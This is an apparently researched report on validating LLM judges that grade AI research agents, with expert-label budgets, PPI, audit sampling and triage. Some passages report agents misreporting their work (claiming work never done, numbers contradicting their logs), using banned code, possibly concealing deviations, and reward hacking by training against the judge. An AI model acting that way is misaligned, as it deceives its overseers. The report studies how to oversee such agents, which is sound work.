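In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 invented 20 variations on existing papers, for example by changing the dataset or reversing the claim. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20. The researchers suggest this is weak evidence of an ability to innovate, and caution that they had never validated the judge on such tasks. These invented tasks are the closest thing in Replica to new research, where an agent can't recall a published result.

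## Validating a judge: how many expert labels it takes and when they expire

An automated judge's pass rate depends on its own mistakes as well as the agent's work. If expert labels show how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, a simple formula can correct the average pass rate. But the labels have to come from enough different submissions, and the measured error rates apply only to the kind of work the experts graded.

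### How judge errors distort a score

Suppose a share p of the leaves in a set of submissions is truly met. The judge passes most of those leaves and wrongly passes some of the others:

observed pass rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Starace and colleagues report that their o3-mini judge had an accuracy of 0.83 on JudgeEval, but they don't give its sensitivity or specificity. If both are 0.83, an agent that truly meets 20% of its leaves scores 0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17, or about 30%, and an agent that meets 40% scores about 43%. The judge's errors pull both scores towards 50% and shrink the gap between the agents from 20 points to 13.

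Scores become more misleading if the judge makes more errors on one agent's work than on another's. Suppose a third agent also meets 20% of its leaves, but writes such tidy code that the judge's specificity falls to 0.70. Its observed score is about 41%, almost the same as the observed score of an agent that meets 40%.

Rearranging the formula gives the true pass rate:

p = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

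Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For the first agent, the formula gives (0.302 − 0.17) / 0.66 = 20%, which is correct.

The correction gives 36% for the third agent if the laboratory still assumes a specificity of 0.83. The first and third agents are equally good, yet their scores differ by 10 points before the correction and 16 points after it. Dividing by J enlarges any remaining error, so a correction based on the wrong error rates can make a comparison less accurate than one based on the raw scores.

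Even a perfect correction applies only to the average, so the laboratory would know roughly how much its agents get right but not which submissions to trust. When 20% of leaves are truly met and the judge has the assumed error rates, 45% of the leaves it passes are unmet.

### How many labels it takes

Estimating an accuracy of 83% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 217 independent labels (1.96² × 0.83 × 0.17 / 0.05²). At PaperBench's maximum of 15 minutes per leaf and $100 an hour, these would take 54 hours and cost about $5,400.

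The correction uses sensitivity and specificity separately, so estimating each with the same precision takes 217 met leaves and 217 unmet ones. If an agent meets 20% of its leaves, experts have to label about 1,085 at random to find 217 that are met. If it meets 90%, they have to label about 2,170 to find 217 that are unmet. Specificity matters most for faithfulness, and measuring it takes more expert labels as agents improve.

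Labels from the same submission are also rarely independent. If the judge overlooks a configuration file, it may make the same mistake on every leaf that the file affects. Survey statisticians account for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (leaves per submission − 1) × intra-class correlation

The intra-class correlation is the share of the variation in the judge's errors that comes from differences between submissions. None of the rubric studies described so far measured it, so the 0.1 used here is an assumption. Five submissions with 416 leaves each, the average size of a PaperBench rubric, supply 2,080 labels. The design effect is 1 + 415 × 0.1 = 42.5, so those labels give about as much information as 49 independent ones.

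| Submissions | Leaves labelled in each | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels | Margin around 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 416 | 2,080 | 49 | 10.5 points |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 41 | 11.5 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 105 | 7.2 points |
| 42 | 10 | 420 | 221 | 5.0 points |

Labelling every leaf in five submissions adds little information over labelling 40 in each. The margins for five submissions are too narrow, because five is too few for the usual normal approximation. The standard small-sample adjustment widens the first margin to about 15 points. JudgeEval covers only five papers, so its published accuracy may have a similar margin of error.

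Spreading the labels over more submissions greatly reduces the number needed, but it doesn't reduce grading hours as much. A grader has to learn how each new submission works, and perhaps read another paper, before labelling its first leaf.

The usual formulas for correcting a judge's scores assume independent items, so their intervals are too narrow when labels are clustered. A bootstrap avoids this by recalculating the estimate on many random redraws of the data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, resamples at the unit that matches the evaluation's design. For rubric grading, that means redrawing whole submissions, not single leaves.

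### Combining many judge scores with few expert labels

A lab may have judge verdicts on thousands of leaves and expert labels on a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines them without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It starts with the judge's average score on the unlabelled leaves, then adds the average difference between expert and judge on the labelled ones. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, confidence intervals based on predictions alone missed the true value in every application tested.

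Suppose the judge passes 30% of 10,000 leaves, and experts label another 200 chosen at random from the same work. The judge passes 34% of those 200 and the experts pass 23%, so the judge's pass rate is 11 points too high. PPI therefore estimates a true pass rate of 30 − 11 = 19%. The experts' labels alone would give 23%. PPI's estimate is lower because the judge passes more of the sample than of the 10,000 leaves, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more good work than usual.

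If the judge is poor, the adjustment can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduces a weight λ:

estimate = expert pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the rest − judge's pass rate on the sample)

A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a λ of 0 uses only the expert labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. When the true pass rate is 20%, the best λ for the judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.83 is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 21% in the example. *PPI++* reports that the tuned version is essentially never worse than either ordinary PPI or the expert labels alone.

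The next table compares the methods for that judge when the true pass rate is 20%. It assumes 200 independent expert labels on randomly chosen leaves and unlimited judge verdicts. The margins use variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Error in the estimated pass rate |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10 points too high |
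| Experts alone | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±7.9 points |
| Ordinary PPI | ±5.5 points |
| Tuned PPI | ±4.5 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction can do worse than ignoring the judge and using expert labels alone. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when this happens. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to beat expert labels alone at even one true pass rate. At 90%, it does so for true pass rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough for the correction to help, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

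In an example from the same paper, about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but it is that narrow partly because the corrected score is exactly zero and a pass rate can't go below zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen when there are many labels, and tuning PPI reduces the variance further. But Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased when the true pass rate changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, whereas PPI then needs labels from the new work. A laboratory using Rogan–Gladen could therefore label one set of submissions and reuse the measured error rates for every later agent, if those rates really were constant.

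The judge's error rates probably aren't constant even within one submission, because SimpleJudge did much better on result match leaves than on code development leaves. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimate that includes these error rates and can let them vary between groups of outputs. A rubric's leaf types would be natural groups, though each group needs enough labels of its own.

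These methods also affect how many labels to plan for. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of expert labels needed to detect an effect of a given size. According to the paper, counting the judge's verdicts as expert labels leads to too small a sample.

### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no method of combining expert labels with judge scores can make each label worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the expert's verdicts and the judge's. Tuned PPI reaches this cap when judge scores are unlimited. For the 83% judge and the agent that meets 20% of its leaves, ρ² is 0.33 and the cap is 1.5, so 200 labels combined with judge scores are worth at most about 300 used alone.

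Their main result is that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts on at least half the items, but on no larger a share than the system it grades gets right. Even unlimited judge scores can then at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

Suppose an agent meets 90 of 100 leaves and the judge is wrong about 10. At best, the judge finds all 10 unmet leaves and wrongly fails 10 of the met ones. Half of its fails are then wrong, and the cap is 1.8. A rule that passes every leaf would match the judge's 90% agreement.

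The proof assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, that experts label independent items chosen uniformly at random, and that the estimate is unbiased for every possible judge. A second version of the theorem covers PPI with judges that give probabilities. Dorner and colleagues also treat the judge's agreement and the system's score as comparable measures of ability, which makes sense when grading a task is about as hard as doing it.

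At first sight, PaperBench falls outside the factor-two result. Its best agent in the main test scored 21.0%, far below the judge's 83% accuracy. But the theorem is symmetrical, because exchanging the words "pass" and "fail" changes neither the agreement nor the correlation. The limit therefore also holds when the judge's agreement is no higher than the share of leaves the agent gets wrong. With an 83% judge, it covers agents that meet less than 17% of their leaves as well as those that meet more than 83%. Most agents in PaperBench's main test scored below 10%, so the limit probably applied to them. (PaperBench scores are weighted averages, so the match with the share of leaves is only approximate.)

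The factor-two result does not apply to agents between those two thresholds, but the cap based on ρ still does. The table shows the maximum number of expert labels that one label is worth, assuming the judge's sensitivity and specificity both equal its accuracy.

| Judge's accuracy | Agent meets 20% of leaves | Agent meets 50% | Agent meets 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
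| 95% | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 16.5 | 25.3 | 9.7 |

A judge with PaperBench's accuracy saves less than half of the expert labels, no matter how many submissions it grades. A judge with 99% accuracy would save most of them, so automated grading is still worth pursuing, but a laboratory has to improve the judge to get past the limit.

Rubric grading is arguably easier than the work it grades, because the agent has to build and run an entire set of experiments, while the judge checks one small requirement at a time and may have an expert's notes. Dorner and colleagues accept that savings can exceed a factor of two in such cases. For instance, if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the agent, their limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. The argument is weaker for new research, where there may be no written account of what correct code looks like, and for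 omissions in the paper, which the rubric may not cover.

It is also weaker under the strict rule that every leaf must pass. A judge that is right on 99% of leaves passes only 67% of flawless 40-leaf submissions. If 90% of submissions were flawless, the judge would agree with the experts on about 70% of all submissions, and the factor-two limit would apply again.

In experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found savings below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Their results also show that raw scores can mislead. If a weaker model provides the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions, and each stronger model is right wherever the weaker one is right, then every additional correct answer counts as a mistake, and the stronger models are ranked in exactly the reverse order. A rubric judge could similarly mark an agent down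 for correct implementations that the judge doesn't recognise.

The later papers on judge-based estimates described here mostly refine the methods and don't dispute the limit. One way around it is to stop choosing items to label uniformly at random, and *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) shows how to do this and still get valid confidence intervals. Dorner and colleagues found that, for leading models, dividing items into groups before sampling rarely let PPI save more than half the labels.

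### What makes a validation expire

A judge's error rates can change when it grades a new agent. Fiedler found this with two judges grading two small language models' answers to exam questions. On biology, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of labels put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI with labels from each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

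The second judge, Gemma 4, is from the same family as one of the models it graded, but its grades showed the same pattern, so a shared model family doesn't explain the gap.

Research agents could produce a similar shift by improving. Suppose the judge detects 95% of missing components but only 40% of subtle errors like the sigmoid. If 90% of an early agent's failures are missing components, the judge's specificity on its work is about 0.90. For a later agent that finishes its code, subtle errors might make up half of the failures, and specificity would fall to about 0.68. A validation on the early agent's work would then be badly out of date, even though the judge had not changed.

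A judge's performance can change as much with a new field as with a new agent. In Fiedler's study, Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 when judging Gemma 3's answers on mathematics and 0.09 on biology. Both subjects come from one multiple-choice benchmark, and research code varies much more. A judge tested on reinforcement learning should be retested against new expert labels before it grades quantum simulations.

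A judge also needs to be validated again when its underlying model changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that absolute scores were likely to fluctuate with a different judge model. Changing the prompt can also shift the scores. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the example verdicts in a judge's prompt and found that too many acceptances among them inflated the judge's pass rate, while too many rejections didn't lower it. It recommends balancing the examples and checking the judge against people on each kind of work.

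A change of judge is the cheapest cause of expiry to fix. As Fiedler notes, a laboratory can run the new judge on the old labelled items without more work from experts. At SimpleJudge's 2025 price, rerunning five labelled submissions would cost about $330, compared with about $6,000 for experts to grade them again. To do this, the laboratory has to keep the code, logs, rubrics and labels, and preferably the experts' reasons too. The experts may not be available later. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions graded by experts, reports that adding newer models gradually becomes infeasible as the organisation loses access to the people who did the grading.

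Old expert labels become less useful for validating a judge if a laboratory keeps adjusting the judge until it scores well on them. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of five grading methods, found that automatic prompt optimisation often added noise or overfitted to synthetic validation data. Expert labels are better data, but there are fewer of them, so overfitting is still a risk and some labels should be kept out of tuning.

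Shared blind spots are harder to detect because agreement between models can hide them. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 language models judge how pairs of sentences relate in meaning. The models tended to make the same errors, so by one measure the panel was worth only about two independent votes. In smaller panels of five or seven models, replacing one or two of the strongest judges with individually weaker ones made the panel's errors considerably more varied, but raised its accuracy by only about 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Code grading may differ, but a laboratory can't assume that judges from three different companies will give independent opinions.

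The same overlap can exist between a judge and an agent. Suppose 20% of an agent's leaves are unmet and the judge would detect 83% of them. If the agent checks its work with the same model and prompt before handing it in, and fixes every failure it detects, only 3.4% of leaves remain unmet. But if the judge gives the same verdicts the second time, it passes all the remaining failures, so its specificity on the finished work is zero.

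Training an agent against the judge may have the worst effect, because training rewards whatever the judge passes, including its mistakes. Inherent trained Faraday on its judge's scores. If training lowers the judge's specificity from 0.83 to 0.70, an agent whose true score stays at 20% will appear to improve from 30% to 41%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, experts would have to label roughly 165 independent unmet leaves from before training and another 165 from after.

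Testing the judge on submissions designed to fool it, which Starace and colleagues left to future work, could reveal some weaknesses before an agent learns to exploit them, but the test still needs human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studied judges for agents that improve themselves. Human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Every agent and judge came from the same model family. The paper acknowledges both limitations, which mean that most of its agreement figures compare one model with another and could miss a blind spot that the two share.

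### A minimum standard

Fiedler offers a checklist for reporting judge-based results, which includes stating whether scores are corrected, where the labels came from and what the judge's error rates are. For faithfulness grading, a reasonable standard for calling a judge validated would go somewhat further:

- The developer names the exact judge, including its model version, prompt and tools, and the agents, field and types of leaf that the validation covers.
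- Experts label a random sample of that work without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two experts independently label part of it.
- The developer doesn't use these labels to choose or tune the judge.
- The results give sensitivity and specificity separately, with intervals that treat the submission as the unit. Code development leaves have their own figures.
- Any comparison between agents uses error rates measured on each agent's work.
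- Experts label new work when the agent or field changes, and after any training against the judge. A new model or prompt has to run again on the stored labels.

The standard also has to specify a precision. The widest margin that seems useful is 10 points on a specificity of 0.83, which requires about 54 independent unmet leaves. With ten unmet leaves from each submission and an intra-class correlation of 0.1, that rises to about 103 unmet leaves from 11 submissions. To find that many, experts would have to label about 130 leaves if agents meet 20% of them, or about 515 if agents meet 80%, which would take 32 or 129 hours at PaperBench's ceiling.

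These hours are for one agent in one field. Based on published results, none of the judges for PaperBench, Replica, SA-Bench or AutoMat meets this standard. PaperBench comes closest in the kind of labels it collected, and its developers could probably calculate the missing sensitivity and specificity from labels they already have.

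## Dividing scarce expert hours over a large volume of research

Validating a judge takes expert hours, and so do writing rubrics and grading submissions by hand. A simple formula adds up the three costs:

expert hours per submission = R/k + f × G + V/N

R is the time it takes to write one rubric, and k, the rubric reuse, is the number of submissions that share a rubric. Experts grade a share f of the submissions by hand, spending G hours on each. V is the time they spend validating the judge, and N is the number of submissions the judge grades before it must be validated again.

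Suppose R is 40 hours and G is 12. Both numbers are rough. PaperBench's rubrics took "many tens of hours" each, and Starace and colleagues assumed 12 hours of grading in their cost comparison.

### Why rubric reuse matters so much

PaperBench's 646 runs cover 20 papers, so each rubric was used for about 32 runs, and creating it took about 1.2 expert hours per run. Grading by hand would add 12 hours per run. An automated judge therefore removes about 91% of the expert time, not counting the time spent validating the judge.

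In original research, if every study has its own method, k is 1 and each study needs its own 40-hour rubric. Rubrics for a thousand studies take 40,000 hours, which is 20 years of work for one person, or $4 million at $100 an hour. Automating the grading saves 12 of the 52 hours per study but leaves the 40 hours spent writing the rubric.

The table also includes the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, in which nine agents attempted each of 15 tasks. Their rubrics were cheaper because a model drafted them, so the row shows what hand-written rubrics would have cost.

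| Case | Rubric reuse (k) | Rubric hours per submission | Hours with hand grading | Share saved by automating the grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 32 | 1.2 | 13.2 | 91% |
| Lee and colleagues' tasks, with hand-written rubrics | 9 | 4.4 | 16.4 | 73% |
| Original research | 1 | 40 | 52 | 23% |

With these values of R and G, the rubric costs more than hand grading whenever fewer than about 3.3 submissions share it.

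A laboratory can raise k by having several agents attempt the same method, but this doesn't reduce the expert hours needed to answer a question. With nine attempts, the rubric takes 4.4 hours per attempt, yet the laboratory has still spent 40 hours on one method. The laboratory saves expert time only if different studies share parts of a rubric. For example, if 30 of the 40 hours go into the parts covering training and evaluation code that 20 studies share, the rubric takes 11.5 hours per study (30/20 + 10).

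Sharing rubrics across tasks may be difficult. Lee and colleagues' integrity rubrics check for problems that could occur in any field, but the team still tailored them to each task because the items cover that task's own quantities, protocols and likely failures.

If a model drafts a rubric for each study and an expert can review it in nine hours, a thousand studies need 9,000 expert hours. Checking the reports from a direct search for discrepancies might take an expert about an hour per study, or 1,000 hours in total. Both figures are rough, and both methods can miss discrepancies.

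The last term, V/N, is small only when each validation covers many runs. The higher of the two estimates for a minimum validation was 129 hours, or 12 minutes per run over 646 runs, but that validation covers one agent in one field. PaperBench tested several agents on papers from 12 topics, and ten such validations would add two hours per run, more than the rubrics did. A laboratory that replaces its agent after every 50 studies would spend 2.6 hours per study on validation.

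### How much work there is to check

The best public figures on the volume of automated research come from Anthropic's post of 17 September 2026. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised.

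The number of running agents doesn't determine the number of studies, because some of the agents were doing ordinary engineering and many may work on one project. But even a small yield of studies would overwhelm the experts who write rubrics by hand. If one agent in a hundred finished an original study each week, experts would need to spend 12,000 hours a week writing rubrics for the 300 studies, which is full-time work for 300 experts.

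*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the review, so others cannot easily check the conclusion.

The evidence is better on what happens to human review when output grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

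The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

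Reviewers did more work than before but covered a smaller share of the code. If the shares and the volume are measured from the same baseline, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that the reversal rate misses some defects and maintainability problems. It would be an even weaker signal for research, because an unfaithful implementation may not annoy anyone the way a faulty product feature can annoy a customer. It can run smoothly and produce a believable result that nobody has a reason to reverse.

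The figures from Anthropic and from He and colleagues do not measure how many studies were finished. A pull request is much smaller than a study. The median pull request labelled as AI-written changed 66 lines, whereas an expert grading a study may have to follow a method through a whole repository.

Anthropic has met the same constraint in its own engineering, where human code review has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The article connects this to Amdahl's law, under which the steps nobody has sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Lee and colleagues' agents took 1,943 hours to produce 135 submissions, or about 14 hours each. If one expert then spent 52 hours writing a rubric and grading the result, each study would take about 66 hours. An agent that finished instantly would shorten that by only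 22%.

Automated grading has no trouble keeping up. Lee and colleagues' judge needed 63 hours for all 135 submissions, or 28 minutes each.

### What an audit sample can establish

An audit sample is a random selection of submissions that experts grade in full. Experts use it to estimate how often a laboratory's studies are unfaithful, and the expert time it takes hardly grows with the number of studies. The table shows how many audits it takes to estimate a rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

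| Studies produced | Audits needed | Share audited | Grading hours at 12 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 198 | 20% | 2,376 |
| 10,000 | 240 | 2.4% | 2,880 |
| 100,000 | 246 | 0.25% | 2,952 |

Precision depends mainly on how many studies the experts grade, and very little on how many they leave out. A hundredfold increase in research output requires only 48 more audits to keep the same precision.

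Suppose experts grade 300 randomly chosen studies and find them all faithful. If a fraction p of the laboratory's studies were unfaithful, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of its studies are unfaithful. At 12 hours per study, the grading takes 3,600 hours.

This total excludes the time needed to write rubrics. If each audited study has its own method and so needs its own rubric, each audit takes 52 hours and the total rises to 15,600 hours. For a laboratory with a thousand studies, that is less than half of the 40,000 hours needed to write a rubric for every study. The audit total stays the same if the laboratory produces ten thousand studies.

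If one of the 300 studies is unfaithful, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the laboratory would need about 473 audits in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. Experts' mistakes also raise the limit. If they overlook a fifth of unfaithful studies, 300 audits that find no failures show only that the rate is below about 1.25%.

Current agents would be unlikely to come close to 300 clean audits. If 72.1% of submissions contain a discrepancy, as Fei and colleagues found, the chance that ten in a row are clean is about three in a million. Audits get more expensive as agents improve, because a small audit is enough to show that a system is unreliable, but showing that it is reliable takes a large one.

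The number of audits needed also grows with the number of separate questions. A laboratory that wants a 1% limit for each of ten research fields needs 300 clean audits in every field, or 3,000 in all. It needs new audits when it introduces a new agent, since the old sample is weak evidence about the new agent's work.

The people who run the agents shouldn't choose the sample of projects for experts to grade, because they may know which projects went badly. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its employees'. Outsiders with that access could draw the sample instead.

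Even an audit that finds no unfaithful studies doesn't clear any individual study that the experts haven't graded. If experts grade 300 of 10,000 studies and find them all faithful, as many as about 97 of the other 9,700 could still be unfaithful, and nobody would know which ones.

The average rate can be especially misleading for the results that people care about most. Suppose 1% of studies are unfaithful, half of those produce a striking result because of the error, and 2% of faithful studies produce a striking result. Then about 20% of the striking results come from unfaithful studies (0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0198)), which is about 20 times the average rate.

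Someone therefore has to decide which individual studies, and which parts of them, deserve an expert's time.

### Grading only the claims that matter

A study may contain dozens of experiments but have only one or two claims that anyone will use. An expert could grade the rubric leaves that support those claims and skip the rest. If a claim depends on 20 of a rubric's 90 code development leaves, grading those 20 takes five hours at PaperBench's limit of 15 minutes per leaf, compared with 22.5 hours for all 90.

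Rubric weights are one way to choose which leaves an expert grades. In the small rubric for the network with the sigmoid, the layer branch has 3/5 of the total weight, and the leaf requiring an unrestricted scale and shift has 2/3 of that branch's weight. This leaf therefore has 40% of the total weight, twice as much as any other. An expert who graded only that leaf would have found the discrepancy.

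But the weights don't exist until someone has written the rubric, so choosing leaves this way reduces G but not R. To reduce R, the writer would have to cover only the important claims from the start, and would still need to understand the whole method well enough to know what those claims depend on.

PaperBench results show that a partial grade can miss a lot. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code development requirements. For agents running o1, scores on the two versions correlated at 0.48, so one score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other. When the agent software kept o1 working until time ran out, o1 scored 43.3% on code development, 4.5% on execution and 0% on result match.

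Code development leaves are the ones that compare the code with the method, so someone checking only faithfulness might accept a weak correlation. But the quantum error-correction program would pass such a check even though the search in its code never ran.

A fault outside the selected part can also undermine the claim. In the encoder example, an expert who graded only the encoder's code would have missed the earlier step that clipped the rewards. To choose safely, the expert has to trace everything that feeds into the claim, which takes up some of the time saved by grading only part of the work.

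Seeing the results first can also bias the choice of claims, because an agent's paper naturally emphasises the experiments that worked. Lee and colleagues avoided this by having the scientist state the conditions for success before any agent started, and a laboratory could do the same for its own projects.

### Sending disagreements to experts

Another option is to run two automated judges and send experts only the leaves on which they disagree. This works well if the judges make different mistakes.

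Suppose two judges grade 1,000 leaves, of which 200 are truly unmet, and each judge is wrong 17% of the time on both met and unmet leaves. If their errors are independent, the judges disagree on 282 leaves. Experts need about 70 hours to settle these at 15 minutes each. They miss only about six unmet leaves, which both judges passed.

Now suppose each judge also makes half of the other's mistakes. They disagree on only 170 leaves, which cuts the experts' work to about 43 hours and makes the process look more efficient. But it now misses 17 unmet leaves, almost three times as many as before.

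Some overlap between judges is likely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper in 20.9% of their criticisms, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers and 5.1% for a human paired with an AI.

Two reviewers can both notice a real problem, so overlap doesn't prove that the AI reviewers shared errors. The scientists judged 81.8% of the criticisms raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. The overlap does suggest that a second AI reviewer adds less new information than a second human. A panel of three AI reviewers addressed 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticised, but made only 46.3% of the humans' specific criticisms. If AI judges have similar gaps when they check code, they will agree that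 nothing is wrong, and no expert will see the problems they missed.

Experts should therefore also grade a random sample of the leaves on which the judges agree. In the second example, the judges agree that 613 leaves are met, but 17 of those (about 2.8%) are actually unmet. A random sample of 100 of the 613 would contain about three unmet leaves on average. Grading the sample takes another 25 hours and gives the laboratory a rough estimate of how many faults the judges all miss, though it finds only a few of them.

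### Checking results that other work depends on

It makes sense for experts to spend more time checking a result that decides how a laboratory trains its next model than checking a side experiment. An unfaithful implementation could be very expensive in the first case but may do no harm in the second.

A full check is worth its cost when

chance that the study is unfaithful × chance that the check detects it × loss avoided > cost of the check

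At $100 an hour, writing a rubric and grading one study costs $5,200. If 20% of studies are unfaithful and the check detects 80% of those, it is worth the money when relying on a wrong result would cost more than $32,500. That cost is lower than $32,500 for many small experiments and far higher for a result that determines a large training run.

For software, He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. They consider the best way to allocate human attention across AI output an open question, and their study doesn't test any particular rule.

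Anthropic already uses a form of triage to monitor its agents' behaviour. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000, reach a person. This shows how few cases people see when volume is high, but the system looks for dangerous or unauthorised behaviour, so it isn't evidence that triage works for faithfulness. If those 50 cases were studies that each needed 12 hours of grading, they would occupy 15 full-time experts.

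Ranking results by importance is difficult mainly because their importance changes. An agent may run a quick experiment that nobody considers worth checking, and other agents may build on it within days. A laboratory could check a result when other projects reuse it, for example before a third project relies on it. This requires a record of which studies use which results.

Small risks also accumulate. If a study relies on ten minor results, each with an independent 5% chance of being unfaithful, the chance that at least one is unfaithful is about 40%. Checking any one of these results may not seem worth $5,200, but checking the study that combines them might.

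### Requiring logs and a list of deviations

A laboratory can also shorten each check by asking agents for better records. It seems particularly useful to require that every number in the paper trace back to a log entry and that the agent list each point where its code departs from the stated method.

With good logs, an automated search can leave only a few cases for people to review. PaperBench forbids agents from using the original authors' code, so Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for banned web addresses and reviewed the matches by hand, finding ten violations in 646 runs. The reviewer only has to read a few lines around each match, but the search would miss an agent that found the same code at an address missing from the list.

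Lee and colleagues told agents in advance that traceable logs were required, yet 114 of the 135 submissions failed the integrity check. Agents often claimed work they had never done or reported numbers that contradicted their own records. Apart from GPT-6-Astra, only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 passed the check on any task, with six and four passes out of 15, respectively.

These counts come from an automated judge whose integrity verdicts are largely untested, but they suggest that asking for honest records isn't enough to get them. The logs were still useful, because the judge needed them to compare the reported numbers with what had happened. An expert can also confirm a conflict between a paper and a log much more quickly than a subtle error in the method.

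Logs record what a program did, which may differ from what the paper's method requires. A log from the network with the sigmoid would show a normal training run with plausible test errors. If the log recorded every number correctly, the submission could pass a traceability check and still be unfaithful to the method.

A list of deviations addresses this more directly. The expert can start with the deviations the agent declared and decide whether each one matters, which may take minutes. None of the studies discussed so far tested such lists separately, so the time saved has not been measured. An agent can only declare deviations it detects, so if it wrongly treats the sigmoid as part of the method, it will leave it off the list. The expert could also miss an important deviation in a long list of trivial ones.

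The list is more useful when combined with an independent search for discrepancies. If the search finds a discrepancy that the agent declared, the expert only has to judge its importance. If the agent didn't declare it, either the search is wrong or the agent misunderstood or concealed something, so the expert should review that case sooner.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a laboratory produces 1,000 original studies and has 10,000 expert hours to check them. At 52 hours per study, experts can write rubrics for and grade 192 of them, less than a fifth.

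If experts spend all their time on the 192 most important studies, they will learn nothing reliable about the other 808. If they choose the 192 at random, they will get a good estimate of the overall defect rate but leave most of the important results unchecked.

Under a mixed plan, experts might grade the 140 studies that most other work depends on, which takes 7,280 hours, and a random 50 of the remaining 860, which takes 2,600. They could spend the last 120 hours checking undeclared discrepancies that an automated search finds in the ungraded studies.

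If all 50 randomly audited studies are faithful, the share of unfaithful studies among the 860 is probably below about 6%. If ten are unfaithful, the best estimate is 20%, with a 95% range from about 11% to 33%, or about 95 to 285 studies, most of them still unidentified. The laboratory could still use ungraded studies as leads for further work, but it would need to grade a study before relying on its result.

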